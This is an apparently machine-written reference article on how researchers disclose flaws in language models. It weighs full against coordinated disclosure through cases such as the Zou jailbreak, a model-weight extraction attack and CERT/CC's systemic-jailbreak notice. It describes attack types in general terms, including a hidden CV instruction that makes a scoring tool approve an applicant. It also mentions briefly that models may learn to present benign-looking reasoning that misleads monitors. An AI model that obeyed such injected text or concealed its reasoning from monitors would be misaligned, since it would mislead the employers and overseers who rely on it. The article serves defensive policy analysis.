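# Publishing Risk Analyses of Language-Model Reasoning While Withholding Attack Details

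## What a risk analysis of model reasoning contains and what can be withheld

A large language model generates text by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Researchers inside and outside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google study how these models fail, and many publish their analyses so that developers can fix the failures and outsiders can judge the risk. The same analysis may also help a reader cause the failure on purpose. Researchers therefore have to decide how much of an analysis to publish, which depends on what it contains.

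### From input to output

A user's question is only part of what a model receives. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives the example of a financial assistant. The developer writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, that tell the model to be helpful and concise. When a user asks about a company's operating cash flow, software around the model searches a collection of documents and adds the company's quarterly results to the question. The model receives the instructions, question, earlier conversation and documents as one stretch of text, called the context, and generates its answer from all of it.

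Many models also write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Each step influences the ones after it. In an agent, the model can also output commands to tools, such as a web search or a program that sends email. The tool's result goes back into the context, and the model continues from there. The model may repeat this loop many times for a single request before the user sees anything, so an early mistake or piece of malicious text can affect every later step.

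Developers use safeguards, measures meant to stop harmful outputs, both inside and outside the model. They train the model on human feedback to refuse certain requests, and train it further on simulated attacks. For safeguards outside the model, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review to which over 100 experts contributed, lists filters on inputs and outputs, monitors that scan the chain of thought, human approval of important actions, and sandboxes that limit what an agent can access. The review also warns that chain-of-thought monitoring can be unreliable, and that a model can learn misleading behaviour if its developers train it to produce benign-looking reasoning. An analyst of model reasoning therefore has to check the written steps against what the model does.

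### The main kinds of flaw

A flaw is a condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of its safety, security or use policy, whether or not anyone intends harm. This definition follows *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common system for reporting AI flaws. *FLARE-AI* reserves "incident" for events that have already led to harm, loss or a policy violation.

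Jailbreaks are probably the most familiar kind of attack. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that a user gives a model to make it produce what its safeguards should block. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one crowd-sourcing effort that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Most jailbreaks are narrow. Developers worry far more about universal jailbreaks, because a single one works across a wide range of harmful requests.

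In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will process for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiting tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model does so, although the employer had asked only for a score. The more tools the system controls, the more damage an attacker can do. In the worst case, David C writes, the attacker can do anything that direct access to those tools would allow.

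Reasoning errors can occur without an attacker. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) define them as responses that depart significantly from expected logical coherence, relevance or factual correctness. Sometimes the model fails at a task. In subtler cases it appears to succeed, but its answer can change when the information is reordered, the question is reworded without changing its logic, or an irrelevant detail is added. Much of the survey's evidence comes from older models, so it is a better guide to the kinds of error than to how often current models make them.

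Song and his co-authors print examples of each failure they cover and maintain a public collection of the research. This seems unobjectionable, but the boundary between an innocent error and an attack is less clear than the three kinds suggest. The same survey links inconsistent moral reasoning to susceptibility to jailbreaks. Explaining why a model fails can help someone who wants to make it fail.

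### One bad input and a system-level analysis

A screenshot of a chatbot giving a forbidden answer shows one bad input. The developer can block that input and still know little about why it worked or what the next one will look like.

A system-level risk analysis explains how a failure arises from the way a system's parts pass information and authority to one another. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) sorts fifteen failure modes by where they arise. Some occur in the model's own reasoning even when the prompt is correct. Others come from the prompt and context before the model generates anything. A third group arises after generation, from tools, business rules and communication between agents, and a test of the model alone would miss many of these.

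*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) is a longer example. Schwarz, an independent researcher, divides a deployed system into a user interface, a stage that prepares the input, the model, its memory, and the surrounding planning and tool software. He then looks for places where one stage accepts another's output without an independent check, which he calls trust inheritance. His 41 risk patterns describe these weaknesses, and he proposes fixing them in the system's architecture by labeling each piece of text with its origin and rechecking a plan before anything acts on it.

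He tested three commercial models and one local model in August and September 2025, usually with 50 or 100 trials per model in each experiment, and he connected no tools. Where a pattern depended on an image reader or a similar component, he supplied the text that the component would have passed on. He argued for some patterns without testing them. The experiments support the claim that models escalate on unchecked text, but they are much weaker evidence of what follows in a working agent with real permissions.

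A cautious author can use this kind of analysis to explain a failure without printing any attacks. However, an analyst who follows a failure from stage to stage comes close to describing an exploit pathway, which is the ordered sequence of steps from a trigger to a harmful result.

### Five levels of detail

An author can describe a finding at five levels of detail. The ordering, which is this reference's own, runs from least to most specific. The right-hand column applies each level to an invented finding about the CV-scoring tool.

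| Level | What the author publishes | The CV-scoring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence and frequency | That the failure happens, and how often | Hidden text changed the score in a stated share of trials |
| 2. Mechanism | The general cause, without the inputs that produce the failure | The model receives the employer's instructions and the CV as one text |
| 3. Conditions | The models, settings and circumstances in which the failure appears | It appears in two named models when no recruiter reviews the score |
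| 4. Method | A procedure for producing triggers | A way to write hidden text that succeeds against such tools |
| 5. Triggers and outputs | Working triggers, with what the system produced in response | The exact hidden sentences and the tool's replies |

A trigger is the specific input or condition that causes the failure. Operational detail means the triggers, exploit pathways and harmful outputs that would let a reader repeat the attack. Level 5 consists of operational detail, and level 4 gives a reader enough information to produce it. The levels measure how much a publication discloses, not how severe the flaw is, so a level 2 account of a serious flaw may do more harm than a level 5 account of a trivial one.

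Ordering the levels by specificity also ranks them only roughly by danger. A developer can block the exact wording of a published trigger within hours, but a method for finding triggers keeps producing new ones after the old ones stop working. Level 3 can also be a problem, because defenders need to know which systems are exposed, but attackers can use the same information to choose targets.

In practice, publications mix levels of detail. Schwarz published failure rates, mechanisms, test conditions and sanitised prompts, but withheld the high-risk triggers and full transcripts, which he reserved for the affected companies and peer reviewers. This is redaction, the removal of part of a document before publication, with or without a stated reason. In the risky outputs he published, he replaced file paths, system calls and similar details with placeholders but kept the order of the steps, so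 readers can follow the pathway but lack the details needed to carry it out.

### Why specific information usually carries more risk

The concept behind all such withholding is the information hazard, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Bostrom sets aside false information, though it can also do harm.

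Bostrom distinguishes several ways information can be hazardous. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification. His example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance that "a suitably prepared developer requires".

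Detail matters because someone who learns only the general idea must do the remaining preparation, and few people have the skill, time and equipment for it. Each added detail reduces that work and increases the number of people who could finish it. The help an attacker gains beyond what is already available by other means is usually called uplift. A working trigger gives uplift to nearly anyone who can copy text, while a description of the mechanism gives it mainly to people who could have run the experiments themselves, although it may save them weeks.

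Bostrom also argues that vagueness does not guarantee safety. Merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it, so even a level 1 report carries some hazard. He also describes an attention hazard, in which someone draws attention to an especially potent idea that is already public. An adversary has many avenues to search, and pointing out the promising ones shortens the search. Conspicuous secrecy may also shorten the search, since an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal something can infer that it is valuable.

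Bostrom catalogues harms but expressly declines to estimate how common or serious they are, or to weigh them against the benefits of openness, so his catalogue doesn't settle what to publish. Classifying a finding as an information hazard is a reason to consider withholding it, but the size of the hazard must still be determined empirically.

### How these flaws differ from software bugs

Computer security researchers have argued about disclosure for decades, and AI researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary. Four differences between the fields limit how much of computer security's disclosure practice AI researchers can adopt.

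A software advisory can explain a bug in prose and leave out the code that exploits it. This is harder with a language model, because the exploit may be ordinary language and the explanation may need very little rewording before it works as an input. The model predicts the next token from a single sequence of tokens, with no division between commands and data. NIST describes this flaw as similar to the one behind SQL injection, an attack in which text that a visitor types into a website's form runs as a command to the site's database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by marking the visitor's text as data, which the database engine then never executes. David C accepts the similarity but considers the comparison dangerous, because it leads engineers to expect an equally complete fix for language models.

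One flaw can affect several developers' models. NIST calls attacks "transferable" when they work on models other than the one on which someone found them. A faulty software library can similarly affect many products, but its maintainers can write one patch for all of them. Competing AI companies have no common component to patch, and a company that receives a report does not by default pass it on. Longpre and colleagues say that researchers repeatedly came to them with flaws that implicated several developers and asked where to report them. The answer was often several separate systems, each with its own requirements. A researcher who tells one company and then publishes may expose the other companies' customers.

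A fix is often a filter or a round of retraining that works only most of the time. Developers need specific examples of a failure to train against it, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result as a "cat and mouse" game in which attackers keep finding new ways through. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its second key update, reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts, even though defences had improved that year. If a safeguard stops 93% of individual attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. Real attackers learn from each refusal, so their chance of success against such a safeguard is probably higher.

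Partial fixes also make it harder to decide when to publish. An embargo is the agreed period during which people who know of a reported flaw keep it private. In software, the natural time to end it is when a patch is released. If a model's developer can only reduce an attack's success rate, someone has to decide what rate counts as fixed, and a published trigger may work again after slight rewording.

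Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and nobody can recall them after release. A company that runs its model on its own servers can update it for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. Hosting sites can remove the weights, but not the copies that people have already saved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risks from open-weight models as international and irreversible, and the models' safeguards as relatively easy to remove.

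A trigger published today will keep working against old copies of an open-weight model indefinitely, which is a reason to withhold it. But someone who has the weights can often retrain the safeguards away and has little need for a jailbreak, so publishing one may give them little extra help. The decision is harder when a flaw found in an open model can also be exploited in a more capable closed one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models to look for such flaws where the closed model's provider can't see them.

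### Four positions on publication

Under full disclosure, researchers publish a flaw with all its details as early as possible. Under coordinated disclosure, they first report it to those who can fix it, then publish after a fix or an agreed embargo. Others publish the mechanism, and perhaps the conditions in which the failure appears, but withhold the trigger and the method for producing it. Those who favour confidentiality share the finding only with the developer and a few trusted recipients.

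## The case for publishing the full attack

The argument for full disclosure is older than computing. Nineteenth-century locksmiths disputed whether to keep the weaknesses of locks within the trade or tell the public. In an 1883 article on military ciphers, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher system must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if an enemy steals it. Only the key, which its users can change, has to stay secret. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle. A language-model filter that works only while attackers don't know its rules would violate this principle.

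Kerckhoffs's principle, however, is about design, not publication. Petitcolas, who put Kerckhoffs's article online, points out that a method can stay secret as long as its designer treats it as public. A developer could follow the principle by testing safeguards against people who know everything about them, and still publish nothing. Supporters of full disclosure must also show that secrecy makes the people responsible for a system neglect it.

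### Pressure on the vendor

Bruce Schneier, a security writer, argues for publishing attacks in full in his 2007 essay *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. A flaw in a program mostly harms its users and costs the vendor very little. Vendors therefore treat flaws as a public relations problem, and Schneier wants full disclosure to make that problem worse so that vendors fix the flaws.

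Schneier supports this with a short history. Researchers first reported flaws privately, and vendors ignored them or threatened legal action. Researchers then announced that a flaw existed but withheld the details. Vendors called such flaws "theoretical" and kept ignoring them until a hacker used one. Schneier writes that vendors started to fix the flaws only when researchers published everything.

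Announcements of security flaws without details are the nearest precedent for a redacted analysis of a language model. In *Faux Disclosure*, Schneier (2006) passed on an essay about one such case, in which two researchers at a security conference in Las Vegas showed a video of themselves taking control of an Apple laptop in less than a minute. Viewers can't use a video to check the claim or find out whether their own laptops have the flaw.

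Schneier accepts that a researcher may give the vendor a head start, but he thinks this works only while the vendor expects publication to follow. Michael Scheidell described a strict version of this practice in a 2007 post to the Bugtraq security mailing list, *RE: seeking comments on disclosure articles*. He reasoned, "If I found it, someone else can," so he published if a vendor did not respond within five days, though he did not require a fix by then.

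### Whether publicity speeds up fixes

Schneier's essay contains no figures, but Arora, Krishnan and colleagues tested the claim about vendors in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They used records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and from CERT, a centre that receives reports of flaws and coordinates fixes with vendors. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. If that chance stayed constant over time, disclosure would cut an average wait of 100 days for a patch to a little over 40. In an earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), the team estimated that instant disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days.

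Vendors also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT had not disclosed. In the earlier version, the team suggested that CERT's contacts with vendors and the quality of its analysis might explain this. If so, some of the benefit came from having a respected coordinator, which a researcher who simply posts an attack online lacks.

Nobody assigned flaws to public or private disclosure at random, so the effect of publicity is hard to isolate. A 2016 Shape of Code blog post, *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?*, re-examines the team's data on flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, vendors patched privately reported flaws sooner, perhaps because people report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, the blogger concludes that privately reported flaws took 35% longer to patch, a figure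 later revised to 63%.

This seems to be a misreading. The blogger's model estimates the rate at which patches appear, so a 35% increase for private reports would mean faster patches. The same output gives positive values for severe flaws and open-source vendors, both of which Arora and colleagues associate with quicker patching. The blogger also admits the model fits the data poorly. The post therefore doesn't support the claim that publicity works. The 2010 estimate is better evidence, and the paper reports consistent results from a second public data set, but it is one team's analysis of software from two decades ago.

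The speed of patching is only one consideration, because attackers can use a published flaw until the patch arrives, and afterwards against anyone who has not installed the patch.

### From software patches to language models

Disclosing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, but Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warn in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that this "cannot be assumed for AI research". In one respect, the case for publishing is stronger with hosted language models than with other software, because customers don't have to install a fix.

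It is less certain that the developer has an adequate fix. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that developers can usually implement a fix once they know of a jailbreak, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. But they also quote Google's view that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". If Google is right, publicity may persuade a developer to spend more on the problem but won't produce a fix within weeks. Publicity also won't fix downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

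Outsiders can't yet repeat the patch study on language models, because developers don't publish how long they take to fix jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call developers' response speed "opaque" and want an independent body to publish time-to-fix figures for each model. As one sign that outside pressure matters, they point out that Anthropic recently opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks without a secrecy agreement, after the US government reportedly suspended access to its Claude Fable 5 model. Its programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons remained closed. This example shows how a company treats researchers, but is only indirect evidence of how fast it fixes jailbreaks.

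### The attack that Zou and colleagues published

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues released *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the best-known case of full publication in AI. They had automated the writing of jailbreaks, which previously took much manual work. They developed the attack on open-weight models and found that it often worked on closed ones too, including ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

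They published the method, the code, a set of harmful test requests and examples of what the models produced, which puts the release at levels 4 and 5 of the scale of detail. They had told the companies that ran the closed models beforehand, which gave the companies time to block some examples, and they expected the printed examples to stop working. But they doubted that anyone could fully fix the underlying weakness, since researchers in computer vision had struggled with a similar one for ten years.

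Zou and colleagues said they published their full attack because the techniques were straightforward to implement, similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and any dedicated team would have discovered them eventually. They also argued that manual jailbreaks were already circulating widely, so the additional harm would be small "for the time being". They expected the risks to grow as people let models act on their own, and thought it better for everyone to understand the danger before then.

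These are mostly claims about uplift, and the paper gives some grounds for doubting them. The authors write in their conclusion that most earlier attacks had failed against models of this kind, and that theirs seemed to advance the state of the art substantially. Both claims can be true if the ingredients were public and the working combination was new. But an amateur who could only run the code would gain much more from it than a dedicated team that could have found the combination itself. The judgement that little harm would follow was also about the chatbots of 2023. A researcher with a jailbreak for a current model can't rely on that judgement, because a current model can give an attacker far more help.

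### How often attackers already know

Schneier and Zou both rely on the idea that publication tells attackers little they couldn't find out themselves. Recent experience with software supports them. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, wrote that bugs found with AI tools are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* (2026). The Linux project now tells people to treat such bugs as public and report them directly to the relevant maintainers. According to its documentation, as quoted by Slashdot, several researchers often report the same bug on the same day.

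Those researchers were running the same tools on the same public code. People who attack a closed model can't inspect it that way, so they may find different jailbreaks. But there may be many to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. When jailbreaks are this numerous and easy to find, an attacker gains little from a published example, and a developer gains little by fixing only that one. This weakens the claim that publishing it makes anyone safer.

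### Tests that other researchers can repeat

Scientists also want the full attack so they can check claims about defences. If a laboratory reports that its new defence stops 95% of jailbreaks, the defence may be strong, or the laboratory may have tried weak jailbreaks. Other researchers can only find out which by running the same attacks themselves.

Such comparisons are harder for language models than for earlier kinds of machine learning. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to vague definitions of safety, such as a rule that a model should not produce outputs that can harm others. Two laboratories may read that rule differently and so count different answers as failures. A public benchmark, a fixed set of test requests that anyone can run, removes one source of disagreement. Zou and his co-authors released one such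 benchmark, AdvBench. But a list of requests doesn't specify the attack, so researchers also need the attack code for a full comparison.

Developers can also use the code for defence. In adversarial training, a developer attacks its own model, trains it on the correct response to each attack, and repeats the process. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* calls this the most effective known method for making machine-learning models robust, but leaves open whether it would work against the new attack. This training requires the attacks themselves, which a description of the mechanism alone does not supply.

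*Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later account on the website of the company Gray Swan, claims that its authors' paper set off "a gold rush of research dedicated to both jailbreaking and defense". The authors have an obvious interest in saying so, and they count new attacks as well as new defences among the results.

The scientific argument for publishing the full attack is also weaker than it first appears. Companies keep changing their hosted models, so a published attack may soon stop working, and then nobody can repeat the original test. Researchers can repeat it reliably only on an open-weight model whose weights they have saved. They also need the attack code, but publishing it to everyone is only one way to give it to them.

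### Jailbreakers who post their findings

Much of today's full disclosure comes from independent jailbreakers, who have no paper to publish. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many of them post their findings on X because the alternative is a bounty programme whose terms would bar them indefinitely from discussing those findings. Some researchers want attention or revenge, and others hope to force a quick fix.

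Barton-Cooper's experience resembles the first stage of Schneier's history. In October 2025 he emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence, because a written record of a risk could later help someone prove the company was negligent.

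They think publishing a powerful jailbreak before a fix is unsafe, because malicious users could use it to extract dangerous information. So they do not conclude that he should have posted the jailbreak, and want better reporting channels instead.

### Exposure before a fix

The main objection to full disclosure is that it helps attackers, and software vendors made it long before language models existed. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the publication of flaws "information anarchy" and urged researchers to stop arming hackers, as Schneier (2001) reported in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*. Rich (2007) argued in *How Full Disclosure is Like Torture* that most users lack the time or skill to protect themselves, so they still have to wait for the vendor while attackers start work at once.

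Schneier replies that the flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and that secrecy "prevents people from accurately assessing their own risk". A customer who isn't told about the flaw may keep trusting a system that attackers are already exploiting.

The reply is convincing for some flaws in language models. An employer who learns that hidden text can manipulate its CV-scoring tool can have a recruiter start checking every score that afternoon, without waiting for the developer. But to do this, the employer only needs to know how the attack works and under what conditions. The exact hidden sentences would help its security staff test the tool, but they would help a dishonest applicant more.

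A jailbreak usually endangers people who don't use the model. If a terrorist uses a jailbreak to help design a weapon, reading the jailbreak does not protect the potential victims. Other AI companies could use the details to test their own models, but a researcher can send them the details privately.

Full disclosure is easiest to justify when a developer could fix the flaw but has ignored a private report, and when defenders need the complete attack to protect themselves. If the developer is already working as fast as it can, publication exposes people to attack without speeding up the fix.

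## Reporting to the developer first and publishing later

Coordinated disclosure gives a developer a deadline to fix a flaw before it is published. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call this a hard-won compromise between researchers and software vendors. Governments have since made parts of it compulsory. US civilian agencies must have a policy on receiving reports, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt coordinated disclosure, as Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee note in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024). AI researchers have borrowed the procedure, which has worked well for some flaws in language models but much less well for jailbreaks.

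### From report to publication

The process has five steps: report, confirmation, embargo, fix and publication. Before reporting a flaw, the researcher works out what an attacker could do with it. Under the security firm NCC Group's *Global Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2025), staff start with this investigation. The researcher then reports the flaw privately to the company that can fix it. A message to a general enquiries address may never reach an engineer, so the *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises companies to set up a dedicated email address or web form.

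The company tries to reproduce the flaw and decides whether to accept the report. The company and the researcher agree on an embargo, which traditionally lasts up to a few months, though some organisations have begun to shorten theirs. During the embargo, the researcher can still tell other affected companies privately. The company prepares a fix, and ideally the researcher tests it. Then one or both publish, usually with credit to the researcher. NCC Group's policy allows faster publication in exceptional circumstances, which presumably include an attack already under way.

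A coordinator can take over the reporting when a researcher doesn't know every company that a flaw affects or gets no answer from some of them. The best-known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that since 1988 it has accepted reports, arranged fixes with all the affected vendors and published advisories when the fixes were ready. No single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely once CERT/CC has it. But CERT/CC can't order a vendor to fix anything, and its main leverage is that it will eventually publish.

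### The extraction of part of a commercial model

One AI case followed the procedure almost exactly. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an ordinary customer could recover some of a commercial language model's weights by sending it queries, a kind of attack called model extraction. The team recovered only one layer and saw no immediate practical consequences, but nobody had previously taken such precise information from a deployed language model.

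The team gives the dates in an accompanying post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They had known of the method since 2020, but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial models. They built a demonstration in November and in December notified every company whose service they knew to be vulnerable. They also told several companies whose services weren't vulnerable, because a variant of the attack might work on them. After a 90-day period Google changed its API, the interface customers' programs use to reach its models, and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024. The team published after both companies had made their changes.

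The researchers also asked permission before attacking. They tested five commercial models, all from OpenAI, because they could not get advance permission for any others. According to a note to their results, they did not carry out the full extraction on three of the five, to protect the weights, and estimated the cost instead. OpenAI helped them confirm that the attack worked, and they deleted the data afterwards.

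Carlini and colleagues published an internal dimension, which indicates a model's size, for three models that OpenAI had since retired. At OpenAI's request, they withheld the same number for two versions of GPT-3.5, though OpenAI confirmed that their figures were correct. They published the full method, along with its cost and a list of possible defences. On the scale of detail introduced earlier, this was a level 4 publication with some of the level 5 outputs removed.

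The team withheld information about OpenAI's products but published how the attack worked. It had reason to publish the method, because the companies had already changed their APIs and attackers were likely to find the weakness anyway, as another group had done independently. Readers can't check the two withheld numbers, but they can judge the method from the team's tests on six open-weight models, whose dimensions are public. The attack's estimate was off by at most one for five of the six, and the team had an explanation for the sixth.

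The API changes made the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Providers that had never offered the relevant API option, including Anthropic, had nothing to change.

Coordinated disclosure was unusually easy here. The developers could restrict an API instead of retraining a model. The harm was small, and because it fell mainly on the companies themselves, they had a strong reason to act. Nine of the fourteen authors worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI, which must have made it easier to find the right person to tell. An independent researcher who finds a universal jailbreak has few of these advantages.

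Engineers at Dropbox also had a good experience with OpenAI. In January 2024 they told OpenAI that its models were still vulnerable, in some circumstances, to an attack that extracts training data. Dropbox's *Bye Bye Bye* says OpenAI confirmed the flaw, made changes and let them publish before the end of the disclosure period it had asked for. Another team had already reported an attack of this type to OpenAI and published after 90 days, according to Cattell and colleagues, but this evidently had not ended the problem.

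### Two jailbreaks that affected many companies

The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers a harder case, in which two jailbreaks, reported by different people, worked on many companies' services with almost the same wording. It lists eight services for the first, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and seven for the second.

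CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, giving the first five companies 50 days' notice and X 17. Microsoft's Copilot is among the affected services, but Microsoft is not on the list of notified companies.

In the notice, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) writes that various vendors have provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreaks. The public record contains a statement from only one of them, DeepSeek. CERT/CC lists the status of the other six companies as unknown and records no statement from them. Some may have fixed the flaw without commenting. But one of the main reasons to read a software advisory is to find out which services still have the flaw, and customers can't learn that from this notice.

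Embargoes and fixes are of little use if the researcher and the developer can't agree that there is something to fix. In its reply, DeepSeek called the finding "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an architectural vulnerability, so CERT/CC's record lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, although the same notice includes DeepSeek among the services on which it works. DeepSeek seems to have accepted that someone could get past its safeguards while denying that this was a vulnerability.

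CERT/CC described the general approach of each jailbreak in a few sentences and printed no prompts. That was sensible when so few companies had confirmed a fix, but it may not have achieved much, because a reader can sometimes turn a description of a jailbreak into a working one with little effort. CERT/CC also judged the two jailbreaks to be of low severity on their own. If a jailbreak had reliably produced instructions for a weapon, the same seven weeks of near-silence would have made the decision about what to publish much harder.

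### Deciding what counts as a flaw

The standard definition of a software vulnerability doesn't fit a dispute like DeepSeek's well. It covers weaknesses that harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, so it leaves out many model failures, such as bias. Models also make mistakes in normal operation. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where reporting one missed email is of little use because everyone expects some errors, but an easy way to get any email past the filter is worth reporting.

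Under their proposal, coordinated flaw disclosure, each report is judged against the developer's claims about its model. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, which is narrower than Longpre and colleagues' definition. The developer states the intent and scope in a model card, a public document describing what the model is for and where it fails. A researcher submits sample inputs and the unwanted outputs, and argues that they violate the card. The developer checks whether the samples support the claim, then whether the behaviour is in scope.

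If the developer rejects the report, the researcher can appeal to an independent panel. The developer may have confidential data showing that the samples are unrepresentative, and the panel can examine the data without publishing it. If a report is accepted, an automated system keeps the samples and reruns them on later versions of the model, because a flaw can return after retraining. The stored samples would be a collection of triggers, so whoever held them would have to keep them secure.

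The panel would have been useful in the DeepSeek dispute. But the developer still writes the card, and Cattell and colleagues let it exclude known problems that it does not intend to fix or cannot fix within a year. For example, they accept that prompt injections are out of scope for a language model released without protections. Their "common use" clause limits this freedom by bringing a use into scope once enough people adopt it. That would stop a developer from excluding a popular application, though perhaps not from listing jailbreaks as a known limitation.

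In September 2025, Britain's NCSC and AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*. It sets out principles for developers' disclosure programmes covering "safeguard bypasses", the agencies' term for jailbreaks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the agencies want each programme to have a clear scope and developers to deal with known weaknesses before inviting reports. They also want reports to be easy to track and reproduce.

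Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the principles draw partly on AISI's work judging a public competition to attack AI agents. The two agencies insisted that a developer have mature security and disclosure processes before starting a programme, since it may otherwise mishandle the reports. They also warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work, and that a programme does not by itself make a model safer. They left open how to judge severity without knowing where a model is deployed, and how companies should handle attacks that transfer between models, a problem CERT/CC had encountered five months earlier.

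### One report for several recipients

Longpre and colleagues released the reporting system FLARE-AI in 2026 to try to solve this problem. It builds on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, and follows that paper in accepting every kind of flaw, whereas most existing channels accept only some.

The team surveyed 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and public databases. Three let reporters remain anonymous, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Most asked only for the model's name, although developers said they also needed its version, how the reporter had accessed it, and the reporter's location. Only two systems, CERT/CC's and Google's, asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to. Recipients considered this information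 critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, nine of them from AI developers and infrastructure companies. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found. People who send reports wanted a short form, but those who receive them wanted more information. FLARE-AI therefore requires only six fields but offers up to 30. Three opening questions determine the rest of the form: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.

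The researcher can then send one standardised report to any number of developers, coordinators and databases, or download it and send it by hand. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy, which matters because a store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. Each additional recipient could still leak a working jailbreak, so a researcher might reasonably share the flaw's existence and mechanism widely but send the trigger only to companies that can fix it.

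FLARE-AI can make reporting easier, but companies may still not respond. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up fixes, and they consulted mostly North American and European organisations.

### Whether developers take reports in

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI companies from product lists by the research firm Gartner. It found that 36% had no channel for receiving vulnerability reports, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. About 40% ran bounty programmes, which pay for valid reports.

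The share of companies without a channel varied widely by type. Only 8% of model providers lacked one, compared with 68% of companies selling platforms for data science and machine learning. Model providers are usually the ones who can retrain a model or change its safeguards, so the 36% average probably overstates how hard it is to report a flaw in a leading model. Even among model providers, only about half mentioned AI flaws or products.

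A developer's reporting channel may also exclude the type of flaw a researcher has found. Piao and colleagues found that 90% of the policies addressing model extraction accepted reports of it, while 27% of those addressing jailbreaks accepted jailbreak reports. This may help explain why Carlini and colleagues had a smoother experience than most jailbreakers. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents. Most of the incidents involved harmful content, while the companies focused on technical vulnerabilities.

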